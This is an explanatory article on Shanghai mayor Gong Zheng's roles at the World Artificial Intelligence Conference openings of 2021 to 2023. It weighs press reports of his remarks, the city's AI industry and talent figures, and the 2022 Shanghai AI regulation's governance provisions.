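# Gong Zheng at the openings of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021 to 2023

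## Who spoke at the three openings, and what was recorded

Gong Zheng (born 1960) is a Chinese politician who led Shanghai's government from March 2020 until September 2026, at first as acting mayor. Shanghai hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event with speeches, forums and a trade exhibition, together with central ministries and national science bodies. The first conference, in 2018, drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) listed the municipal government first among the co-sponsors of the 2023 conference.

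Gong was mayor at all three openings but had a different role in each. In 2021 Gong chaired, and the head of the city's Communist Party gave the main address. In 2022 Gong gave the host's speech. In 2023 Gong attended, and the Party secretary again spoke. The 2022 speech is the only one by Gong at these openings of which the press reported more than a sentence.

Gong has since left office. Kashevarova's *Мэр Шанхая подал в отставку* (2026), a short item for a Russian state news site, quoted the city's notice of 4 September 2026 that the standing committee of the municipal people's congress had accepted Gong's resignation and made Zhu Zhongming acting mayor. The city gave no reason. The congress elected Zhu mayor on 30 September (The Beijing News, *朱忠明当选上海市市长*, 2026).

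### Party secretary and mayor

The mayor of a Chinese city ranks second to the secretary of the city's Communist Party committee, which stands above the municipal government. The mayor is normally also one of the committee's deputy secretaries, as Gong was. Li Qiang, the Party secretary when Gong arrived, also sat on the Politburo, the small group of senior leaders who direct the Party nationally.

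Under this ranking, the Party secretary usually gives the address on the city's behalf at a large public ceremony, and the mayor chairs, opening the proceedings and calling the speakers in turn. Shanghai did the same at Gong's first WAIC, on 9 July 2020, which was a largely online "cloud summit" because of the pandemic. Li gave the speech and Gong, still acting mayor, presided, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020).

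The city of Tianjin, which runs its own AI congress, does the same. In June 2022 its Party secretary, Li Hongzhong, spoke and the acting mayor, Zhang Gong, presided, according to a press release carried in The Indian Sun, *The 6th WIC kicks off in Tianjin* (2022). A year later the new Party secretary, Chen Min'er, spoke and Zhang, by then full mayor, presided, according to AAP's *The 7th World Intelligence Congress opened in Tianjin*. Although publicity of this kind is a poor guide to what an event achieved, it is about the best evidence there can be for the order of the programme, because the organisers set that order.

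So a mayor's silence at such an opening is ordinary, and is not evidence of how much the mayor cares about AI. A speech probably isn't either, because a mayor who speaks is filling the city's slot on the programme.

### 2021: Gong in the chair

The fourth WAIC opened on the morning of 8 July 2021 and ran until 10 July. *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021), from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, gives the English theme as "Intelligent Connectivity, Inspirational Cities". The Chinese theme, 智联世界 众智成城, is a pun on an idiom meaning that the common will of many people is as strong as a city wall.

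Xinmin Evening News (2021), a Shanghai newspaper, reported in its headlines the next day that Li Qiang had spoken, that Xiao Yaqing, head of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), had also given an address (*zhici*), and that Gong had chaired (*zhuchi*). The article gave four paragraphs to Li's speech, on AI as a driver of the city's digital transformation, and one to Xiao's. Its only information about Gong was that the mayor had chaired; it reported none of the mayor's remarks. The economy commission's English notice covered Li's speech but did not mention Gong.

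The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a co-host, also confirms the role in *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai*, which describes the ceremony "with Shanghai Mayor Gong Zheng presiding". Kankanews (2021), the website of a Shanghai broadcaster, ran essentially the same article as Xinmin, sentence for sentence, including the stands that the officials visited before the ceremony. Both outlets were evidently passing on one official text, so they count as a single source for what happened that morning.

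In the English-language press, Shanghai Daily's *The growing influence of AI stressed at WAIC opening* (2021) contains the only known words from Gong at the 2021 opening. "As the largest economic center," Gong said, the city "will always stand in the forefront of pursuing AI development." The quotation appears between one from Li and one from Xiao, all three attributed with "said", and the article does not mention that Gong was chairing. A reader relying on this article alone would conclude that all three officials gave speeches.

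Most likely, Gong said something like this when welcoming the guests, as a chair does, and the reporter picked out a line. This is an inference. The Chinese reports, which carefully record rank and procedure, include no remarks by Gong to compare it with.

Li's quotation in the same article offers a rough check on how closely the English follows what Gong said, because a long Chinese summary of Li's speech exists. Shanghai Daily quotes Li as saying that "the development of AI should drive the digital transformation of the city." The corresponding passage in the Chinese summary is a clause in a much longer sentence, about treating AI as an important driving force for advancing the city's digital transformation across the board. The English is shorter but keeps the sense. Another quotation in the article is less reassuring. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, appears to say that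 a 15 percent gain in traffic efficiency would raise GDP by 24 percent, a figure so large that somebody has probably dropped a decimal point. It seems fair to treat Gong's sentence as the gist of a remark in a reporter's English, and not as evidence that he said "always" or meant "forefront" rather than "front rank".

Even taken at face value, the sentence only commits Shanghai to staying ahead in AI because of the size of its economy. It does not mention what AI is good for or what might go wrong with it.

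### Chairing and speaking in translation

The usual English equivalents of the verb *zhuchi* ("chair", "preside over", "host") mislead readers. At a working meeting in China, the most senior person normally chairs and also gives the instructions. Wenhui Daily (2022), another Shanghai newspaper, used the verb this way on 30 August 2022, when it reported that Li Qiang had chaired a meeting of the city's epidemic-control group and that Gong had attended. At an opening ceremony, the same verb describes the job of the second in rank, who introduces the main speaker.

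"Presided over" marks Mayor Gong as the lower-ranking of the two city leaders at WAIC, but someone reading the phrase in English may take him for the leading figure of the day. "Host" is even more misleading, because it can mean the city that holds the event, the official who chairs it, or a presenter, and by 2022 the presenters were not human.

### 2022: Gong gives the speech

The fifth WAIC ran from 1 to 3 September 2022. Its English theme was "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse". Ye (2022) gave the Chinese version, 智联世界 元生无界, in a report on the closing day. The character *yuan* (元) is the first in the Chinese word for "metaverse", the shared virtual worlds then popular with technology companies.

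In 2022 Gong, the mayor, "delivered a speech at the opening ceremony", according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022). China Daily's *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2022) reports that Jin Zhuanglong, by then the head of MIIT, addressed the audience by video. The programme was similar to that of 2021, with one address for the city and one for the ministry, but the mayor spoke for the city instead of the Party secretary.

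Shanghai Daily's English-language website, SHINE, went further and called it Gong's "opening keynote speech" in *AI ready to reshape all industries as WAIC speakers share visions*. That label probably overstates it. Chinese reports of the 2021 opening distinguished the officials' addresses from the keynote speeches, which company heads and scientists gave later in the morning. If the organisers kept to that format in 2022, Gong gave a welcome address that included some figures, rather than a keynote.

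Nobody seems to have recorded which official chaired. SHINE mentions two "virtual avatar hosts", Shen Xiaoya and Xi Jiajia, computer-generated presenters who appeared at the ceremony and in the online sessions. They may have done the introductions, or a deputy mayor may have chaired without the English-language press reporting it.

No explanation has turned up for why the mayor spoke in 2022. Li was still Party secretary and had chaired the epidemic-control meeting only days before the opening. That meeting called for stricter precautions at major events, but the report of it does not connect them with the choice of speaker at WAIC. Li may have been travelling or busy with other Party business, or the organisers may have wanted a change. None of these possibilities is firm enough to build on, and there is even less reason to read the speech as a sign that Gong had taken a personal interest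 in AI.

Only parts of the speech have been found. China Daily has the longest account, which quotes two sentences, about fifty words in all, and then paraphrases. The quotations concern the size of Shanghai's AI industry, its technology and its share of the country's specialists. SHINE adds a sentence or two of paraphrase on the same points. No Chinese text or other transcript has been found, nor any Chinese summary as long as the one Li's speech received in 2021. This is a little odd for such a large event. Ye counted 121 sessions and more than 638 million online viewings, so a recording of the opening probably exists.

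Without the Chinese text, there is no way to tell how much of the fifty words is Gong's. The quotation explains that "AI enterprises above a designated size" are firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, which looks like an addition. The category is standard in Chinese statistics, and a mayor addressing a largely Chinese audience of officials and executives would hardly need to define it. A translator or editor at China Daily may well have added the definition for foreign readers. The figures in a passage like this are likely to be sound, since the city had them prepared and the newspapers repeated them, but the wording is much less certain.

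Gong's words exist in full for other occasions. Gong (2024), in *Report on the Work of the Government*, set out the city's record and plans before the municipal people's congress on 23 January 2024, and the city's foreign affairs office published the whole text in English. A work report has to be printed because it is a formal document that deputies deliberate on, whereas a conference address has no such status and its record depends on what reporters chose to include. The work report is not evidence of Gong's private opinions, since he delivered it on behalf of the municipal government.

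### 2023: Gong in the audience, or in the chair

By the sixth WAIC, Li Qiang had become China's premier and Chen Jining was Party secretary of Shanghai. The conference opened on 6 July 2023 and ran until 8 July under the theme "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future" (He, 2023, *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai*). Generative AI, which produces text and images, dominated the programme that year.

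Chen gave the city's address. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), which the Shanghai Information Office reprinted from Shanghai Daily, includes a photograph of Chen speaking at the ceremony, but its text describes both Chen and Gong as "attending". Xu Xiaolan, a vice minister, spoke for MIIT.

The fullest Chinese account, in Wenhui Daily (2023), is harder to use because the report runs from the front page to page 3, which opens in the middle of a speech and does not identify the speaker. The speaker is almost certainly Chen. He promises greater effort on the healthy development of AI and says the whole city's strength will go into it, so this is the city's address. Xu's remarks for the ministry follow directly, just as the minister's followed the Party secretary's in the 2021 reports. Chen is also the city leader shown speaking in the Shanghai Information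 Office's photograph. The passage could easily be credited to Gong, the mayor, because he had delivered the host's speech ten months earlier, but its remarks on security and ethics are best read as Chen's position as Party secretary and are not evidence of Gong's.

It is still unclear whether Gong chaired the 2023 opening. The front page of that day's Wenhui Daily would very likely settle it, because Chinese reports of this type name the chair near the top, but that page has not been found. Page 3 lists the city leaders who were present, beginning with Wu Qing, and leaves out Gong, even though the mayor was certainly there. A similar list towards the end of the 2021 report also left out Gong, whom the report had already named as chair. The 2023 omission is therefore consistent with Gong having chaired again, and so is the custom in Shanghai and Tianjin. But the omission is just as consistent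 with the front page having named Gong only as an attendee, as the 2021 report did near the top with two senior guests.

Before the ceremony Chen and Gong toured the exhibition together, looking at chips, large language models and humanoid robots. Wenhui Daily described what they saw but recorded no remark by the mayor. Until the front page or an equivalent report turns up, the sources support saying only that Gong attended the 2023 opening.

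Chen has since lost the post too. CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026) reported on 7 December that Zhang was replacing Chen, whom the authorities had placed under investigation.

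## What Gong said in 2022 about industry, talent, openness and computing power

In the 2022 speech, according to China Daily, Gong said that AI firms above a designated size had a combined output of more than 300 billion yuan in 2021. Gong said that "a complete AI industrial chain has basically formed", meaning roughly that Shanghai had companies at every stage from chips and sensors to software and finished products. Gong added that the city was building innovation platforms faster and introducing more AI chips, had about a third of the country's AI specialists, and would soon have "a batch of benchmark AI applications". SHINE also reported the output and talent figures. It said output was "double the figure in recent years" but did not give a starting year.

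Most of this had already appeared in a five-year plan for the AI industry (2021), issued the previous December by the city's economy commission, which is in charge of the industry. The plan described a "fairly complete" industrial chain with 1,149 key AI firms at the end of 2020, "multi-level" innovation platforms, and AI chips for data centres that had gone into mass production. Gong's claims follow its opening pages closely enough that the same officials probably supplied the material for both. China Daily paraphrased Gong as saying that "the introduction of intelligent chips" was increasing. Given the plan, this more likely means that Shanghai companies were launching their own chips than that chips were being imported.

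In the plan, the commission was more open about Shanghai's weaknesses than Gong was in his remarks at the conference, as newspapers reported them. It admitted that the city had produced few original results that could compete internationally. It also said that most uses of AI were still trials in a single setting, and that few had reached the core business of a traditional industry. This limited use is relevant to Gong's promise of benchmark applications. By the end of 2020 the city had opened 58 "application scenarios", real settings in which companies could try out their products, and the commission wanted 100 in-depth applications by 2025. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the organisers announced model cases from a programme called "AI Empowers 100 Scenarios" at the same ceremony, and Gong was probably referring to something of this kind.

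### AI among the three leading industries

On 8 August 2022, three weeks before the conference, Gong took questions at a press conference on China's previous ten years. Wenhui Daily printed the answers in Chinese. Gong said the tasks the central leadership had given the city included three "Shanghai plans", for integrated circuits, biomedicine and AI. He said Shanghai had put all 102 measures in these plans into effect.

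The official name for the three industries is *xiandao chanye* (先导产业), usually translated as "leading industries". The Chinese term suggests a guide who walks in front. It refers to industries the government prioritizes because it expects them to help others develop, which are not necessarily the largest. In the five-year plan, the commission used a separate label, "key industries", for six broader sectors, including cars and electronics.

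Xinmin Weekly (2022), a Shanghai news magazine, put the combined size of the three leading industries at 1.27 trillion yuan in 2021. Biomedicine accounted for 700 billion yuan (about 55 percent), AI for 305.6 billion (about 24 percent) and integrated circuits for 250 billion (about 20 percent). Gong's "300 billion" is almost certainly the magazine's 305.6 billion rounded down, although the magazine did not mention a size threshold.

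The 24 percent is only approximate, because the three industries overlap. An AI chip is also an integrated circuit, and software that reads medical scans could count as biomedicine. If the city's statisticians had removed the overlaps, the total should be smaller than the sum of the parts. It is slightly larger (1.27 trillion against 1.256 trillion), so they probably counted some companies twice. The three figures may also measure slightly different things. Only 170 billion of biomedicine's 700 billion yuan was manufacturing output, and the magazine did not explain the rest.

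### Whether Shanghai had three quarters of the industry

At the ceremony where Gong gave the figure of 300 billion yuan for Shanghai, Jin Zhuanglong of MIIT said that China's "core AI industrial scale" had passed 400 billion. Neither Gong nor Jin said that Shanghai had three quarters of the country's AI industry, though a reader who compares the two figures will conclude that it did.

The result is hard to believe even before checking the definitions, because Baidu has its headquarters in Beijing, Huawei in Shenzhen and Alibaba in Hangzhou. Gong's own talent figure also makes it doubtful. If Shanghai had a third of China's specialists and three quarters of its output, the average specialist there would account for six times as much output as one elsewhere in the country.

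Gong's figure covered AI firms above the 20-million-yuan threshold, but the newspapers did not report what made a company an "AI firm". Jin's figure was for the "core" industry, a term Jin did not define. Jin's predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, had given the same numbers, 400 billion yuan and 3,000 companies, at a conference in Tianjin that June. Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022) reported them, also without defining "core".

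Chinese forecasts, however, usually separate the core AI industry from the "related" industries that AI stimulates, which are much larger. In January 2022, for example, a Xinmin Evening News article on the Chinese AI company SenseTime cited a forecast that the core industry would exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries 10 trillion.

On 22 September 2022, three weeks after Gong's speech, the standing committee of Shanghai's municipal people's congress passed Regulations on Promoting the Development of the AI Industry (the 2022 Regulation), which defines the industry broadly. Article 2 covers the development and production of AI hardware and software, including key components, intelligent software and intelligent devices, together with related services. It also includes the "related industries" that grow through the use of AI in the economy, daily life and city government, which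 is roughly what a "core" figure leaves out. If the city's statisticians had used a similar definition for 2021, a carmaker or a medical equipment company could have added to Gong's 300 billion yuan but not to Jin's 400 billion. If the related industries really are ten times the size of the core, counting even a small part of them would make a large difference.

Article 2 did not yet exist when Gong gave his figure, so it cannot be the definition behind it. It is only evidence of how the city thought about the industry at the time. Article 38 may be more revealing, because it requires the city's statistics department to draw up a standard for classifying the AI industry, which suggests that Shanghai had no settled standard when Gong spoke.

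The earlier figures give the same impression. In July 2021 Xinmin Evening News put the output of firms above designated size at more than 220 billion yuan, based on "incomplete statistics". This was probably the figure for 2020, because the commission's five-year plan aimed for 400 billion yuan in 2025 with growth of at least 12 percent a year, which implies about 227 billion for 2020. If so, output grew by nearly 40 percent in 2021, more than three times the planned minimum. AI companies may have had an excellent year, but some of the increase may come from a fuller count.

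Shanghai's share is far lower in more recent figures. A research institute under MIIT estimated the national AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025) gives 118 billion yuan for Shanghai in the first quarter of 2025, again for firms above the threshold. Four such quarters would come to 472 billion, or 39 percent of the national figure. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong to add 1,000 AI firms in next three years* (2025) puts the AI industry of Pudong, the city's eastern district, at more than 160 billion yuan and about 40 percent of Shanghai's total. That implies roughly 400 billion for the city, or a third of the national figure.

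Some of the fall from three quarters could be real, since AI companies elsewhere may have grown faster after 2021. But once the national figure includes applications, Shanghai's share of output is close to its claimed share of specialists, so the 75 percent probably came mostly from mismatched definitions. Gong's number is usable as a rough measure of Shanghai's industry by the city's own method, but not as a share of Jin's number.

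### A third of the country's specialists

Gong gave Shanghai's share of China's AI specialists but, as far as the newspapers reported, not the number in the city. Wu Jincheng, the director of the economy commission, said that Shanghai's AI talent pool had grown from 100,000 in 2018 to 180,000. If 180,000 people were a third of the national total, China had about 540,000 AI specialists in 2022. Neither Gong nor Wu stated that total or explained who counted as a specialist.

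In the five-year plan, the commission described an AI workforce that ranged from leading scientists and algorithm engineers to "trainers", a recognised occupation in China that includes people who label data and adjust AI systems. A count of all these workers would be many times larger than a count of researchers, and Shanghai's share might be quite different. The commission acknowledged in the same plan that the city's workforce was unbalanced and lacked top specialists of world influence, so Shanghai could have a third of the workforce without having a third of the best people.

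A vice mayor, Chen Yin, had used the same fraction before Gong's speech. Li Qian's *World-class AI groups emerge in city, vice mayor tells WAIC* quotes him telling a session of the 2021 conference that "nearly one-third of China's AI talent are in Shanghai". China Daily's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026) reports that a January 2026 white paper on AI in the city's manufacturing put the number of AI professionals in Shanghai at nearly 300,000, again about a third of the country's total. That would imply about 900,000 nationwide.

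Shanghai's workforce thus grew by about two thirds between 2022 and the end of 2025, while its share of the national workforce stayed the same. This is possible if the workforce in the rest of China grew at the same pace. It seems at least as likely that officials kept repeating a convenient fraction without recalculating it. The figure of nearly 300,000 also almost exactly matches the commission's target for 2025.

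### Openness and foreign companies

No report of the three openings mentions Gong speaking about foreign companies. Gong may well have welcomed foreign guests in the unreported parts of the 2022 speech, as hosts usually do.

The best-known call for openness came from Li Qiang in 2021. Kankanews reported that Li wanted Shanghai to join global innovation networks and to open up its innovation platforms, data and "application scenarios", while working more closely with foreign cities, companies and research institutes. "Openness" here means both giving outsiders, including Chinese start-ups, access to resources that the city or large companies control, and cooperating with foreigners. A city could easily do a lot of the first and little of the second. The economy commission put Li's wording into the five-year plan almost unchanged, so by 2022 it was city policy. At the 2022 ceremony, Jin also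 promised that MIIT would "stick to opening-up and cooperation". Gong would have had no reason to disagree with either of them, but these are other people's statements.

Gong did speak about foreign investment at the August press conference, though not in connection with AI. When asked about the city's annual import fair, Gong said that foreign investors had put a record 22.55 billion dollars into Shanghai in 2021 and that the fair had helped. When a Reuters reporter asked more directly what Shanghai would do to attract foreign capital and talent, Wu Qing, the executive vice mayor, answered instead.

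Foreign companies took part in the conferences. Ye listed the heads of Qualcomm and Meta among the business leaders at the 2022 event, and Ren (2022), in *[In Photos] World AI Conference Opens in Shanghai* named Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive. Jayne Leung, the president of Meta China, said that AI and the metaverse could help to promote Chinese-made products abroad. That pitch made sense for Meta, whose main services are blocked in mainland China. Unity, an American maker of software for video games, helped to build the conference's virtual venue. A year earlier, a virtual presenter that Xinmin Evening News called "Microsoft Xiaoice" had appeared on the conference's channel. This is evidence of whom the organisers invited and who thought it worth coming, but not of what Gong thought foreign companies should be allowed to do in Shanghai.

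Article 28 of the 2022 Regulation, which followed the speech, requires the city to take measures to attract leading AI companies from China and abroad to set up headquarters in Shanghai, and Article 11 names WAIC as one of the platforms for international cooperation. But in Article 22 the legislators encouraged research institutes and companies to make core AI technology "independent and controllable", a standard phrase for reducing reliance on foreign suppliers. They evidently wanted foreign companies to come, but did not want the city to depend on them.

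### Computing power and American chip restrictions

There is also no record of Gong speaking about computing infrastructure at any of the openings. The 2022 remark about AI chips comes closest, but it was about products that Shanghai companies were bringing out, not the data centres where such chips would run.

Nothing connects Gong to the comparison of computing power to water and electricity that SHINE printed in 2022. SHINE credited it to unnamed "officials" who described plans for a national computing network, and Gong was one of the officials who spoke that morning, so a reader might reasonably suspect that he made it. But the comparison came directly after a paragraph about Ken Hu, who had used it at the 2021 conference, when he was one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. Ye and Gao (2021) reported that Hu wanted cities to build AI computing centres so that computing power would become a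 widely available and affordable public resource. The reporter therefore more probably took the idea from Hu's speech, or an official had borrowed it from Huawei.

The 2022 Regulation contains a similar idea. Under Article 13, the economy commission and other departments must develop public computing facilities, set rules for sharing them out, and make sure that small and medium-sized companies can afford to use them. The article also encourages companies to trade computing power on a market. Article 32 gives important AI projects priority for energy quotas and grid connections, which matter because data centres use a lot of electricity. Under Article 40, two city departments must promote chips based on China's own technology in large computing projects. By 2025, a centre for AI start-ups had an "ecosystem supermarket" for computing power with 16 suppliers, according to the Science and Technology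 Commission of Shanghai Municipality.

The preference for Chinese chips reflected China's dependence on foreign suppliers. When SenseTime opened a large computing centre in Lin-gang, on Shanghai's south-eastern edge, in January 2022, Xinmin Evening News warned that much of China's AI industry relied on foreign hardware and software, which left others in control of its future. SenseTime expected more than half of the centre's hardware to be Chinese by 2024, which still left a large share to foreign suppliers. The same newspaper page reported that integrated circuits were Shanghai's largest import in 2021, at 304.8 billion yuan. Xinmin Weekly put the size of the city's own chip industry at 250 billion yuan.

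This dependence was in the news in the week of Gong's speech. China Daily's report of the opening links to another of its stories, headed "China opposes US restrictions on shipping of AI chips", though neither Jin nor Gong mentions the restrictions in the report. Gong's claim that the industrial chain was basically complete looks weaker beside that headline, because a chain with a Chinese company at every link can still need foreign chips for its most demanding work. The economy commission had itself admitted in the five-year plan that China lagged behind the most advanced countries in basic AI hardware and software.

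### The 2026 work report

In February 2026, seven months before resigning, Gong delivered a last annual work report as mayor. According to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Gong said that Shanghai would step up its "AI+" initiative, which applies AI across the economy. The city would improve its computing infrastructure, gather data for particular industries, develop "vertical" models (AI systems built for a single field), and encourage wider use of intelligent devices. It would also set up at least 50 advanced smart factories that year.

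Gong had emphasized applications since 2022, when he promised benchmark uses of AI. Support for chips had also continued since then, with the city planning to strengthen its industrial parks for chip manufacturing. Computing infrastructure now came first in the list, though no report of the 2022 speech mentions it. This was established policy, since the city had already written public computing power into law in 2022. The published account mentions industrial clusters worth a trillion yuan, with electronics, health, cars and high-end equipment as examples. It does not repeat the claim about a third of the country's specialists or give a new output figure for AI.

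## Ethics, safety and governance: what Gong said and what others said

In the Chinese and English reports found of the three openings, Gong does not mention the ethics, safety or risks of AI. This is significant mainly for 2022, the only year in which he is known to have given an address. He may have talked about AI risk on other occasions.

Other officials did raise the subject at all three openings, mostly in stock phrases. These phrases cover four separate ideas, which official speeches tend not to distinguish.

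### Four ideas behind the official phrases

"Technology for good" (*keji xiangshan*, 科技向善) is about the purposes people use AI for. At the 2021 opening, for example, Robin Li of Baidu said that people used to talk about AI's commercial value and should now recognise its social value, such as in caring for the elderly, according to Shanghai Daily. In 2022 China's large internet companies made "tech for social good" a theme of their appearances at WAIC, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet giants highlight 'tech for social good' at AI expo* (2022). The phrase doesn't indicate whether a system is safe, because a company with good aims can still release a badly tested product.

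"Agile governance" (*minjie zhili*, 敏捷治理) is about how quickly officials change the rules. Under Article 65 of the 2022 Regulation, the city must write, amend or repeal its rules to keep pace with AI, and explore "sandboxes", where companies try out new products under supervision. The stated purpose is to encourage innovation and give AI more room to develop, so officials can use agile governance to loosen rules as easily as to tighten them.

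The national slogan "balancing development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*, 统筹发展和安全) is hard to translate because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Article 64 uses the word broadly, invoking China's "holistic" doctrine of national security and requiring the city to protect industrial and supply chains. A shortage of foreign chips would be an *anquan* problem in this sense, even if no AI system had caused harm.

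Preventing models and robots themselves from injuring people or acting in ways nobody intended is closest to what "AI safety" usually means in English. It received the least attention in the speeches of 2021 to 2023. A modest example in the Regulation is Article 42, which directs two city departments to have industry bodies draw up standards for testing the safety of intelligent robots.

In 2021 Li Qiang used most of this vocabulary in one sentence, calling for "safer agile governance" that would display the idea of technology for good and give the city stronger institutions. Li did not name any danger that the city should be protected from.

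### What the other speakers said

According to Xinmin Evening News, Li said in his 2021 speech that people should embrace the future warmly, respond rationally to risks and challenges, and better balance development and security. He promised a "Shanghai plan" of laws, standards and supervision as the city's contribution to governing AI worldwide. The "Shanghai plan" for AI that Gong mentioned at the August 2022 press conference was a different one, for industry. Li also wanted WAIC to serve as a "council chamber" for governance, in addition to a showcase and an accelerator for industry.

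Xiao Yaqing of MIIT called that morning for joint discussion of AI governance to improve the conditions for AI's development. Later in the ceremony, former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger discussed AI's place in human history and its global governance with the computer scientist Harry Shum and the consultant Joshua Ramo.

In 2022 Jin Zhuanglong, Xiao's successor, said that MIIT would "coordinate development and safety", according to China Daily. This is probably the slogan Li had used, with *anquan* translated as "safety". The newspaper paraphrased Jin's aim as integrating AI more deeply into the real economy. Ethics and safety got more time in the rest of the conference. Ye listed law and ethics as one of four areas the forums covered, and "trustworthy AI" as one of the topics.

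In the city's 2023 address, the speaker, almost certainly Chen Jining, promised to improve AI standards, safety rules and ethical norms. According to Wenhui Daily, he also called for agility, meaning decision-making that could adapt to changes in technology and industry so that the city could adjust its research priorities in time. This differs from Li's use of the word because it concerns industrial policy and has little to do with regulation.

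At the 2023 ceremony, the organisers also launched a centre for testing large AI models, which the Shanghai Information Office calls the "Large Model Assessment and Collaborative Innovation Center" in English. It is unclear from either account of the opening whether the centre would look for dangerous behaviour or only measure performance.

### From Li's headings to the 2022 Regulation

Li organised the 2021 speech under four headings: a more connected open ecosystem, more active innovation clusters, more widespread "super scenarios" (large-scale uses of AI), and safer agile governance. All four reappear in Article 4 of the Regulation, in the same order and almost the same words. The changes are mainly to word order, so that 更加安全的敏捷治理 ("safer agile governance") became 敏捷治理安全 (roughly, "agile governance that is safe"). The Regulation also keeps Li's ambition to make Shanghai an AI "highland"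 and adds "technology for good" to the article's guiding principles.

The Regulation took effect on 1 October 2022, a month after Gong spoke. Its drafting must have been well advanced by then, so the city already had a position on AI ethics and risk that he could have repeated.

The Regulation's chapter on governance and security consists of Articles 64 to 70, out of 72 in total. The table lists the chapter's main duties and a related provision from Article 16.

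| Article | Who has to act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Those responsible for algorithms that affect the public interest | Nothing compulsory; the city encourages them to submit assessments and explain the algorithm's purpose in terms the public can understand |
| 65 | The municipal government | Keep the rules up to date and treat products according to their risk |
| 66 | A committee of ethics experts | Organise ethical guidelines, assess risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advise city departments |
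| 67 | Anyone who develops or applies AI | Offer nothing that endangers public security, users or their privacy; avoid discrimination, unfair pricing by algorithm and illegal deepfakes |
| 68 | Providers of biometric services, such as face recognition, and their technical suppliers | Put in place secure technical safeguards and a system for managing algorithms |
| 69 | Employers | Set no discriminatory conditions when AI helps with hiring, promotion, scheduling or discipline |
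| 70 | Providers of AI-based public services | Consider the needs of older people, disabled people, women and minors, and offer alternatives where necessary |

The risk rules in Article 65 are potentially the most demanding. The city has to keep a list of high-risk products and services and review whether each is necessary, legitimate and controllable. For medium and low risks, companies disclose information beforehand and officials step in afterwards if needed, which is meant to get new products into trials sooner. The legislators did not define "high-risk" and left the detailed measures to the municipal government, which Gong headed. Gong was therefore officially responsible for the city's AI risk rules, whatever the speech contained, but that responsibility came with the office and is not evidence of Gong's personal view.

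Enforcement looks weak. The Regulation contains no penalties, so a company that breaks Article 67 could be punished only under another law. Article 65 lets departments list minor violations that they will handle with criticism and a talk instead of punishment. The ethics committee can assess and advise, but has no stated power to stop a product. Article 9 encourages people to innovate with AI in any way that laws and official rules do not expressly forbid.

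The prohibitions mostly cover what companies might do to their users, customers and staff, and deal less with the city's own use of AI. Article 60, for example, promotes the installation of cameras and sensors across Shanghai, but it is unclear whether a department that runs its own face recognition counts as a "provider" under Article 68. The Regulation also has no specific provision on a capable system that escapes its operators' control. The closest is the word "controllable" in Article 65, which the legislators did not explain.

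### Growth first, or short summaries?

Gong may have left the risks out in 2022 because he cared about growth, or because governance was the Party secretary's subject and not the mayor's. Or he may have mentioned them and the reporters left that out.

Some 2021 coverage left out such remarks. The Xinmin account includes Li's passages on risk and regulation, but Shanghai Daily quoted Li only on digital transformation, and the English summary from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization also omitted those passages. The summary's phrase "intelligent governance" refers to using AI to run the city, not to making rules for AI. Without the Xinmin account, Li would appear to have said as little about AI risk as Gong.

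The 2022 China Daily report is some evidence on the other side. Its reporter did not leave safety out altogether, since she included Jin's clause about it, but she attributed nothing similar to Gong. That is only one clause, though, in a sentence about the economy. SHINE covered Gong's speech so briefly that its omission of safety is hardly evidence.

Division of roles is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl exchange activities of Shanghai leadership* (2025), a summary of one week in July 2025, gives it some support. That week Chen Jining met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, and spoke of building a robust governance framework. Gong met the head of a committee at Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and invited the fund to work with Shanghai companies on AI, among other fields. But rank could explain those meetings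 just as well. Gong also spoke in the Party secretary's usual place in September 2022, and both Party secretaries included a passage on governance in their own speeches.

For that reason, Gong's speech probably included such a remark too, most likely a sentence or two close to Li's wording, and the newspapers left it out. This is a guess about how officials draft such speeches, and only the Chinese text could confirm it. Growth came first in the city's policy, since Li put governance last of his four headings and the legislators gave it seven articles out of 72. But the whole city leadership shared that priority, and the missing remark is weak evidence that Gong held it more strongly than the others.

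### Governance documents in 2025 and 2026

Governance was much more prominent at WAIC by 2025, when the conference was also titled the "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Li Qiang returned as premier and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, according to Cao's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The organisers also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and an initiative on open-source AI cooperation, according to City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025). At the same opening, Hinton called for cooperation on building AI that does not try to take control away from people. No official is on record as having expressed concern about the systems themselves so directly at the openings of 2021 to 2023.

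A new Center for Global AI Innovative Governance began work at the 2025 ceremony. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) described its tasks as coordinating policy and "capacity building", which here mainly means helping other countries, especially poorer ones, to develop and manage AI. In *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026), Chen Zhimin, the centre's executive director and a vice president of Fudan University, described its main achievement as a founding role in a UN-backed network of capacity-building centres, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. Chen did not mention any work on testing AI systems.

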